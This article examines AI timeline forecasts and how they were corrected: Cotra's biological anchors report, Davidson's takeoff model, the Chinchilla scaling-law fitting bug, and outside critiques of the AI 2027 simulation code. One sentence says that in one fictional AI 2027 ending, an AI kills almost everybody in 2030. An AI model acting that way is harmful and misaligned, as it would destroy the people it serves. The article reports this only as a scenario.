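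Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. The defence is sensible, but it gives a precise median less importance than many readers did.

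David Roodman, whose growth model came out the same year, reviewed the project in April 2020. His main objection, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was to its "ecumenical" approach of mixing anchors. The mixture covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and its middle depends partly on how many high and low guesses the author includes. That choice mattered less than it might have, because the high and low anchors roughly balance. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would give a median in the mid-2040s.

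### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance of it by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 (up from about 15 percent) and 60 percent by 2050. These were personal probabilities, and she did not get them by rerunning the whole model, but she explained which inputs she had reconsidered, roughly in order of importance.

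The first change Cotra listed was to the milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. If such a system sped up the field tenfold, the last ten years of work towards an automated scientist would take one year. The less demanding milestone required a smaller network and a shorter horizon. It also means the medians of 2050 and 2040 don't refer to quite the same event.

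Cotra had put weight on longer horizons largely because she thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She still saw little evidence that developers could train this ability with little compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor with a horizon of about one second, which is close to scaling up a language model. Her original short range had a median of 32 seconds.

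Her starting figure for computation per dollar was also nearly ten times too low. She had used the rental price of an older chip, and large companies paid a third to a half of that price. With her original growth rates, a tenfold correction makes the medium-horizon date a little over two years earlier.

Cotra now thought she should forecast spending and research using a model in which progress depends on investment, rather than simple trend lines. Profitable AI products would attract more investment, and AI might do some of the research itself. She had also given an 80 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would work at some large but not astronomical scale. Two more years of progress, including several benchmark results that arrived sooner than forecasters expected, made her somewhat more confident in that.

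Cotra saw a few reasons to expect later dates, including possible regulation and a new scaling law that called for more training data, but she judged them much weaker. She also described two pressures on her judgement: she might be reluctant to move too far from her published numbers, and most of her friends and critics thought AI would arrive sooner than she did.

Nothing on Cotra's list directly raised her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She had warned in 2020 that she had spent the least time on that input, and later data showed that it was the one she had got most wrong.

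### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's basic comparison between the computation needed and the computation available, and added a feedback loop that she left out. In her report, AI either is or isn't transformative, and algorithms improve at the same rate whatever AI can do. In Davidson's model, AI takes over cognitive work gradually. Automation makes investment more attractive and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can automate more tasks.

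The model therefore needs an input that Cotra's did not have, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap (FLOP are the basic calculations a computer performs). The gap is the effective compute needed for AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people did in 2022, divided by the amount needed for AI that can do a fifth of them. If the gap were 10,000-fold, for example, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would take four years to get from a fifth of the tasks to all of them. A smaller gap or faster growth would shorten that period. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

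The model's public code and web page let outsiders rerun it, and in 2025 John Crox did so with newer data. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be his account of the work, replaced Davidson's figures for algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's and added estimates of how much research AI could already automate. The median date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030. Crox called the model the best single tool for thinking about timelines and accepted its structure, so his rerun mainly tests the inputs.

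Other modellers adopted Cotra's method without using her files. Epoch AI's page on the Direct Approach identifies Cotra's report as the most closely related work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* places GATE in the same lineage.

### The input that proved most wrong

Alexander used Crox's comparison to work out why Cotra's dates had been too late. Her assumptions about spending and hardware prices held up well, even though she made them before the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 percent. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it grew 10.7-fold. The long-run rates in Cotra's spreadsheet are lower and multiply to about 2.6-fold a year.

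Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years because she thought progress would be slower on a transformative system than on a narrow test that researchers could target directly. Later research suggested the opposite, finding faster gains on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68 percent a year.

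Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. However, Cotra's spreadsheet also limits how far algorithms can improve, to 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year from 2025, they reach that limit in just over six years, and the date in the simplified calculation becomes less than a year earlier. Without the limit, it moves from 2044 to 2035. A critic who changed only the halving time could therefore have wrongly concluded that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

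Hobbhahn had complained that Cotra entered hardware prices and algorithmic progress as single values rather than distributions. The model's range of dates therefore left out much of her uncertainty about them. Distributions for both might have drawn attention to the weak input sooner, but only if she had made them wide enough to include 200 percent a year.

The evidence on the anchors is less clear. METR measures how long a task a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns how quickly a system gets useful feedback during training. A system trained with quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks, as Cotra noted in 2020, so progress on METR's measure doesn't show which anchor was right. Alexander nevertheless compares the two and concludes that horizons in the range of seconds are too short, because AI can already do tasks of that length and isn't yet transformative.

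Yudkowsky's objection has had a mixed record. Alexander found that no new approach had made the calculation irrelevant by early 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. However, Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date. Public files helped people find out which of her inputs were wrong, but only after five years of new data.

Cotra abandoned her 2020 median in 2022. A later comment of hers implies a one in four chance of reaching a less demanding milestone than the one in her report by 2028, with a median of 2031 or 2032. Her original model put the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031 or 2032 at 9 to 11 percent.

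## The Chinchilla scaling law: an error found without the original data

A forecast based on computing power has to estimate what a given amount of computation can achieve, and scaling laws provide that estimate. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs to show how far a language model's error falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text. Cotra used an early scaling law, which gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples for her medium-horizon network. A later rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, would give 6 × 10¹⁵ if it applied to her longer examples, and her network would then need about nine times as much computation.

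The later rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), better known as the Chinchilla paper, after a language model that the researchers trained at DeepMind to test their results. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

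L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is a penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is a penalty for its limited training data. A and B set how large the penalties are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. For example, with α at 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by 21 percent.

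Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. Developers can use the formula to find the combination of model size and amount of text with the lowest loss.

### Estimates that should have agreed

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best combination in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text. Second, they compared models of different sizes that used the same amount of computation. For a model with 67 billion parameters, these two methods gave 22 and 25 tokens per parameter. Third, they fitted the formula to all the runs at once. A program started from a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five constants, adjusted each one to bring the predicted losses closer to the measured ones, and kept the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,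 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but did not release the training runs behind these values.

The paper already contained a warning in an appendix table, where the recommended training data for the 67-billion-parameter model is 1.7 trillion tokens by the equal-computation comparison and 4.1 trillion by the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues called the estimates similar in the main text, though they noticed that the formula favoured smaller models at large budgets. They attributed this to a curve in the underlying trend and to a fitting method that gives little weight to small runs. This explanation was reasonable and gave readers little cause to suspect the program.

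The error did little harm to the Chinchilla model itself. DeepMind set out to train it with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for that amount was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the estimate of 40 billion came from the faulty fit. They chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, partly for practical reasons. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

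### Recovering the runs from a figure

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI repeated the formula fit without the original data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They converted a figure from the Chinchilla paper to SVG, a vector format that stores the position and colour of every dot as text. Each dot represented a training run, with the amount of computation on the horizontal axis, the number of parameters on the vertical axis and the loss shown by colour. The number of tokens can be calculated from the computation and parameters.

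They recovered 245 runs. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could read losses only to within about 0.01. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so they had to assume each label was centred on its value. They left out five runs with unusually high losses, all of models trained on very little data for their size, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

| | Printed in 2022 | 2022 values before rounding | Epoch AI's refit |
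|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best size on Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens on that budget | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had left the unrounded values in comments in the paper's downloadable source files. Rounding matters because D is so large. For 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 raises the data penalty by about 13 percent. Rounding caused most of the poor fit to the recovered runs, but even the unrounded constants fitted significantly worse than Epoch AI's.

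The last three rows of the table come from the Chinchilla paper's formula for the best size,

N = G × (C/6)^a

where C is the total number of calculations, a is β/(α + β) and G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ calculations, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The unrounded 2022 constants make G about 1.30 and a about 0.457, which gives 40 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10²² by that number leaves 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. With the refitted constants, G is about 0.12 and a is about 0.513, and the same steps give 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind actually used. The gap widens as budgets grow. At 10²⁶ calculations the ratios are about 92 and 16.

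Following the faulty fit would have hurt a developer's model less than these ratios suggest. If the refitted law is right, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.978, compared with the best possible 1.974 for the same amount of computation. About 13 percent more computation would make up the difference. The ratio of 20 is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run.

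### An interval that was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.46, with an 80 percent interval for the exponent of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an interval about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs. Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs, when it probably had fewer than 500. Their printed calculation, 240 × 2,116, actually gives about 508,000, which is still roughly a thousand times the number DeepMind probably had.

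Epoch AI could show that something was wrong but not what had caused it. After the reanalysis came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained the cause on Twitter. The program that searched for the best constants had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Such a program stops when further adjustments bring too little improvement, and averaging over 400 runs made every improvement look 400 times smaller, so it stopped too early. DeepMind had calculated the interval by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of the runs, and those searches stopped early too. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so they hardly varied between samples.

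The slip also made the code inconsistent with the equation in the Chinchilla paper, which adds up the errors instead of averaging them. A reader who spotted the difference might well have thought it harmless, because the same constants minimize both the sum and the average.

### What the missing data cost

The correction came two years after the Chinchilla paper. The missing data can't explain the whole delay, because the figure and the appendix table with its conflicting recommendations had been online since March 2022. But without the data, anyone checking the fit first had to reconstruct the runs, and few people would do that just because they saw an odd number in an appendix.

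*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, points out that Epoch AI could recover the data only because DeepMind happened to save the figure as vector graphics. A PNG or JPEG image stores the colour of each pixel, not the coordinates of each dot. Even with vector graphics, Epoch AI recovered only about 60 percent of the runs.

A check can be much faster when the code is public. Eleven days after Epoch AI announced its results, the same post reported that Epoch AI's public extraction code had some reference points on the vertical axis in the wrong place, which made model sizes differ by about 10 percent from the post's own readings. Correcting the axis changed A from 482 to 370 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, each a shift of about one standard error. Epoch AI's revised paper of May 2024 kept the original values.

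Other researchers also had to work from scraped data. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues built a scaling law for models that train repeatedly on the same text, and took part of it from points they had read off the Chinchilla paper's charts. Their law favoured smaller models and more data than the Chinchilla rule. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) replaced the part taken from the charts with a fit to Muennighoff's own training runs, and the recommendation reversed in favour of larger models.

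DeepMind does not seem to have issued a formal correction. In June 2026 the preprint's public record still listed only the March 2022 version, so readers who download the paper get the faulty constants without a warning.

### Forecasts that used the faulty fit

Besiroglu and colleagues listed work that had relied on the 2022 constants, including a widely read post by Nostalgebraist about developers running out of training data, a study by Sardana and colleagues of how to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, and several of Epoch AI's own publications. They wrote that many of these results "may need to be revised", but gave no new figures.

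Only one item on the list is clearly part of a timeline forecast. Epoch AI had used the constants to put an upper bound on the computation needed to train AI that could replace human researchers, which is apparently the calculation behind its Direct Approach. That model's changelog ends in March 2024, a month before the reanalysis, so its median of 2029 still seems to be based on the old constants. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a revised date. Cotra's 2020 forecast predates the Chinchilla paper, so the error didn't affect it.

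A simplified example suggests that Epoch AI's constants should have moved the date earlier. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI once a model's loss comes within 0.05 of E, and developers always choose the best combination of size and data. With the unrounded 2022 constants, reaching that threshold takes about 9.5 × 10²⁷ calculations. With Epoch AI's constants it takes 3.6 × 10²⁶, about 27 times fewer, because the penalties start lower and shrink faster. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander reported, the forecast date comes about 17 months earlier. The threshold of 0.05 is arbitrary, and a stricter one would make the difference larger.

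### Later tests of the law

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed another problem in the original paper. It lists the designs and parameter counts of 50 models, and every count differs from what a standard formula gives for that design, by up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the law with both sets of counts, using Epoch AI's public code, and the best ratio stayed at about 20. The ratio began to change with the compute budget when they deliberately added a fixed amount to every count or exaggerated the differences between small and large models.

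Forecasters depend more on how well the law extrapolates, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four collections of training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction. They then found other constants that fit the same runs at least as well and extended each version of the law to 300 times the largest training budget. The amount of computation implied for the same loss differed between versions by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Correcting the Chinchilla constants changed the answer in the simplified example 27-fold, so the choice between equally good fits can matter as much as the original error did.

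Some of that spread comes from searches that again stopped before finding the best constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei followed common practice by averaging the errors and leaving the search program on its default settings. With a grid of starting points close to DeepMind's, this left errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. Averaging made DeepMind's program stop early, so other published fits may have the same fault. Even a better search would not remove the ambiguity. In simulated data, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum still differed 75-fold in the computation they implied.

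Other work questions the cross-check that Epoch AI used and the formula itself. Besiroglu and colleagues had treated agreement with DeepMind's equal-computation comparison as evidence for their refit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in that method, which makes the agreement somewhat weaker evidence. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that usually predicts the losses of unseen training runs better than the Chinchilla formula does. On one large collection of runs, it cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds.

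## The AI 2027 timelines forecast: what an outside reader found in its code

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the program behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast on GitHub. That made it easier to start checking than the Chinchilla fit, for which Epoch AI first had to rebuild DeepMind's training runs from a figure. The *AI 2027* scenario was published on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and its AI becomes far better than people at every cognitive task within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everybody in 2030.

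The story came with five research supplements, which covered computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it can automate coding), the goals AI systems might have, and security. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, with help from FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters. Its simulation is only about 300 lines long. In the notes that accompany the code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, Jurkovic and Lifland explain how to change the inputs in a settings file and invite readers to try their own.

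Lifland told Filan (2026), in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, that work on the scenario began in early 2024 and that its timing roughly followed Kokotajlo's median at that point. The date in the story did not come from this simulation, which depends on METR's time horizon measurements, published only in March 2025. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it, so the timelines supplement mostly explained the team's reasoning. At publication, Kokotajlo's own median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, and in November 2025 they added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings about this.

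### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, and do it 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

The forecast's first method, time-horizon extension, starts from the best public model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 work-months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real company work, but raised his figure to ten work-years because METR's test tasks leave out many of the difficulties of real projects and the people METR timed were often new to the code. His 80 percent range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

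The program draws a doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months, and then picks one of three kinds of growth. In exponential runs the doubling time stays the same. In superexponential runs each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in subexponential runs it takes 10 percent more. Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45 percent, superexponential 45 and subexponential 10, while Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10. The program adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the remaining time because AI will help with AI research.

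The superexponential case has an unusual property that a reader can derive from the write-up. If the first doubling takes T₀, the second takes 0.9 × T₀, the next 0.81 × T₀, and so on. The time for n doublings is therefore

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The bracketed term stays below 1 for every n, so the total stays below 10 × T₀. When T₀ is 4.5 months, the AI passes every finite threshold within 45 months.

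Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 work-months (240 hours) takes 9.9 doublings and about 29 months. Going to ten work-years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings and about 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 83 times as high as Jurkovic's but adds only eight months. Starting from March 2025, the thresholds are reached in August 2027 and April 2028, without counting any speed-up from AI research. Repeating the sum with other values shows that the choice of 10 percent matters far more than the threshold.

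| Change in each successive doubling | Months to 1.5 work-months | Months to ten work-years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will "saturate" it by scoring 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The top AI score was then about 0.6. After saturation, the program extends the time horizon until AI can reliably do coding projects of up to about a month with clear instructions and automatic tests. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between such projects and the real job. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

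| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Because these are medians, they don't add up exactly to the median of the total, but they show where the forecasters disagreed. Without the longer-tasks row, Lifland's gaps add up to about 25 months and FutureSearch's to 62. The first method gave 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The second gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

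### A fitted curve that the program never used

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. He had read the code and corresponded with the forecasters, and Lifland had checked a draft for factual errors.

The write-up of the "benchmarks and gaps" model fits an S-shaped curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time, assumes that scores will level off at around 2.0, and predicts saturation in 2026. But titotal found that the code doesn't include this calculation and instead uses a range of saturation dates that each forecaster typed in. The fitted curve gave a range of roughly early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

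titotal first called this a clear falsehood, partly because he thought the write-up had left out the forecasters' dates. They were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and he withdrew the charge and apologised. He kept the milder complaint that readers would assume the curve fed into the result.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed that the text was unclear and reworded it, but pointed out that the forecasters' dates differed, which couldn't have happened if the program had used the curve directly. The write-up also gave a reason for departing from the curve. No new record score had appeared in early 2025, so the curve probably ran slightly fast. That would justify later dates, but both ends of Jurkovic's range are earlier than the curve's.

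titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling of 2.0. When he let the fitting program choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached, which would mean that AI never saturates the benchmark. The authors had the better of this argument. Known solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0, so a much lower ceiling made no sense.

### The graph that people shared

A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo also shared elsewhere, had a steep curve running through METR's measurements and on to March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the simulation used 10 percent. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When OpenAI's next models landed on the curve, Alexander wrote that they seemed to support the team's prediction. Kokotajlo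 agreed but said it was far too early to tell.

titotal asked which version of the model had produced the curve, and Lifland confirmed that none had. He had drawn a simplified curve that reached a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story, and had run out of time to replace it with a real simulation run.

Months later the authors discovered that the curve didn't match its caption either. The drawing program had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15 percent easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. titotal had noticed a sign of this in June. On the graph, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about 18 months and going from 16 to 30 seconds took about 12, a drop of a third.

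The AI Futures Project apologised but thought titotal had exaggerated the importance of the graph. The graph's curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical simulation run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. New AI systems that landed on the curve were therefore ahead of the actual forecasting model, and the team says it had understated its case. The team seems right about the direction of the error, but people who checked new results against the graph were still testing a curve that nobody had derived from the forecast.

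### A slip that looked like an assumption

The costliest error was in the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. Let p be the share of the way to a superhuman coder that AI has covered since the start of the simulation, and let v be the speed of research on algorithms. With Lifland's median inputs, the first method calculated

v = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^p

Research starts at 1.1 times its unassisted speed, reaches 3.06 times halfway and ends at 8.5 times. The program then averages this multiplier with a constant 1 for computing power to get the overall pace of progress.

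titotal ran the formula backwards from 2025. For earlier years it gives values of v below 1, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down. With Jurkovic's inputs, it implied that AI progress had become 66 percent faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. titotal concluded that the formula was simply a bad one that nobody had justified.

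In their first reply, in June, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they hadn't been able to look closely at this criticism and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. By December they had found the cause. Lifland had meant only AI's contribution to grow exponentially, on top of a constant human contribution:

v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^p

This version gives 1.87 halfway and never falls below 1, however far back one runs it. A commenter on titotal's critique had proposed essentially the same fix. By itself, the correction made Lifland's median in the first method about nine months later.

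The write-up and the code both had the rate of progress rise exponentially from its starting value to its final one, which was not what Lifland had in mind. Because they agreed, comparing them would not have exposed the mistake. titotal found the symptom by applying the formula to years for which people already had a rough answer, a test that doesn't require knowing the author's intentions. Lifland and his co-authors had not tried this before publication, and wrote that they would have caught the bug if they had.

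With the bug fixed, the superexponential runs match METR's older measurements better, and the exponential runs match the earliest ones worse. The authors say the good fit was partly luck.

### How fast growth can accelerate

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

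The formula for n doublings explains why the dates moved so little. Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so starting there requires almost 36 extra doublings. These take another 13 years in the exponential runs. In the superexponential runs they add only about 15 months to the time needed to reach 1.5 work-months, because all the doublings together can't take more than 45 months.

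The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If each earlier doubling took longer by the same rule, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes, so the absurd result disappears. This defends the curve well, but it also means that two inputs users can change separately are linked. In a note added to the write-up in May 2025, Lifland said that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential.

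titotal's more serious question was why anyone should expect this curve at all. The April write-up gave two main reasons. METR's measurements had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. And people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal answered that a recent speed-up could be a temporary bump or the start of a faster but steady trend. He doubted that the second reason applied to AI systems, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects.

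A footnote gave a further argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If older models were released longer after training, the gaps between models were longer than the gaps between their release dates, so progress was slower. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

They now rely mostly on a different argument. An AI that is better than people at every coding task, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. But the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, so growth could stay close to exponential through the range that matters for the forecast. They acknowledged in the April write-up that the argument might reveal little about that range.

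In a later comment, titotal noted that the curve implies that, near its end, an AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI researchers. He could not see what would cause this, since neither computing power nor training data would change much in that time. Lifland answered that very long tasks mostly need the same general skills, such as planning, splitting up a problem and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves slightly at these improves at every step of the task.

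Lifland later tested the curve he had chosen against his own intuitions. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without first working out what his answers implied. His answers implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30 percent less when he compared weeks with years. By his own estimates, therefore, the published curve bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He told Filan that he had originally given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight because he leaned towards superexponential growth but wasn't sure how much empirical support it had, and knew that many others disagreed.

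METR's 11 measurements can't determine which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecast's authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

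Another outside reader, Peter Johnson, objected that the model may count the same evidence twice. The recent speed-up in METR's data was one reason for expecting superexponential growth. But AI tools that help researchers could have caused that speed-up, and the program includes their effect separately. He also argued that the two sources of acceleration determine the headline result almost by themselves, and that the authors should have stated this prominently. Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct and both belong in the model. An appendix he added in May shows the forecast with each effect removed.

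### What the corrections did to the date

Lifland revised the model in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The new version went up on the website in early June without an announcement, after titotal had written most of his critique. Lifland estimated how far each change moved his medians.

| Change in the May 2025 version | Months added, time-horizon extension | Months added, benchmarks and gaps |
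|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 | 8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 | 2 |
| Software's share raised from 50 to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | 4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% figure | 1 | 1 |

Each figure comes from 5,000 simulation runs and could be off by a month or two, so the columns don't sum exactly to the overall shifts of 18 and 15 months. titotal had been especially critical of the last item because the model gave its most influential number a single value with no range, which he thought was crazy. Adding a range barely moved the median. The median depends much more on the value itself, as the earlier table shows, and on the choice of curve.

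With the May changes and the corrected speed-up formula, Lifland's median for the first method went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each from a fund they had advertised for people who found errors. In June they had commented that titotal's points would not significantly move their overall median, then edited the comment to say that the points might.

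They also found a mistake that no outside reader had reported. Lifland had estimated that it would take 6.9 months to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap, but he had reasoned about speed and cost when he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. With that corrected, the same evidence gives either about eight months or nearly two years, depending on which price trend he uses. The error was in his written reasoning, so a reader could have found it without the code.

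The forecasters did not concede the main point. By December they thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 percent. They also defended adjusting fitted curves by judgement and including factors for which they had little data, arguing that they would otherwise have had to allow for those factors informally afterwards. The replacement model they released that month put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than in April, and the AI Futures Project attributes more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

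### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader complaint was that the forecast looked more rigorous than it was. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a casual reader would have seen supplements, charts and code without realising how many of the inputs were guesses. In physics, he wrote, people want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before they act on it, and he thought this one had neither. He had seen people base life decisions on it. He declined to build a rival model, which he expected to be just as shaky, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

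One of the sharper critics said that if forecasters choose the curve and then choose inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Another cited Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt as a formal model that did more harm than no model would have done, because politicians could use its numbers to win arguments. The strongest form of the worry about false rigour is that people may give a guess more weight when it is inside a simulation than when they recognise it as a guess and weigh it by how much they trust its author.

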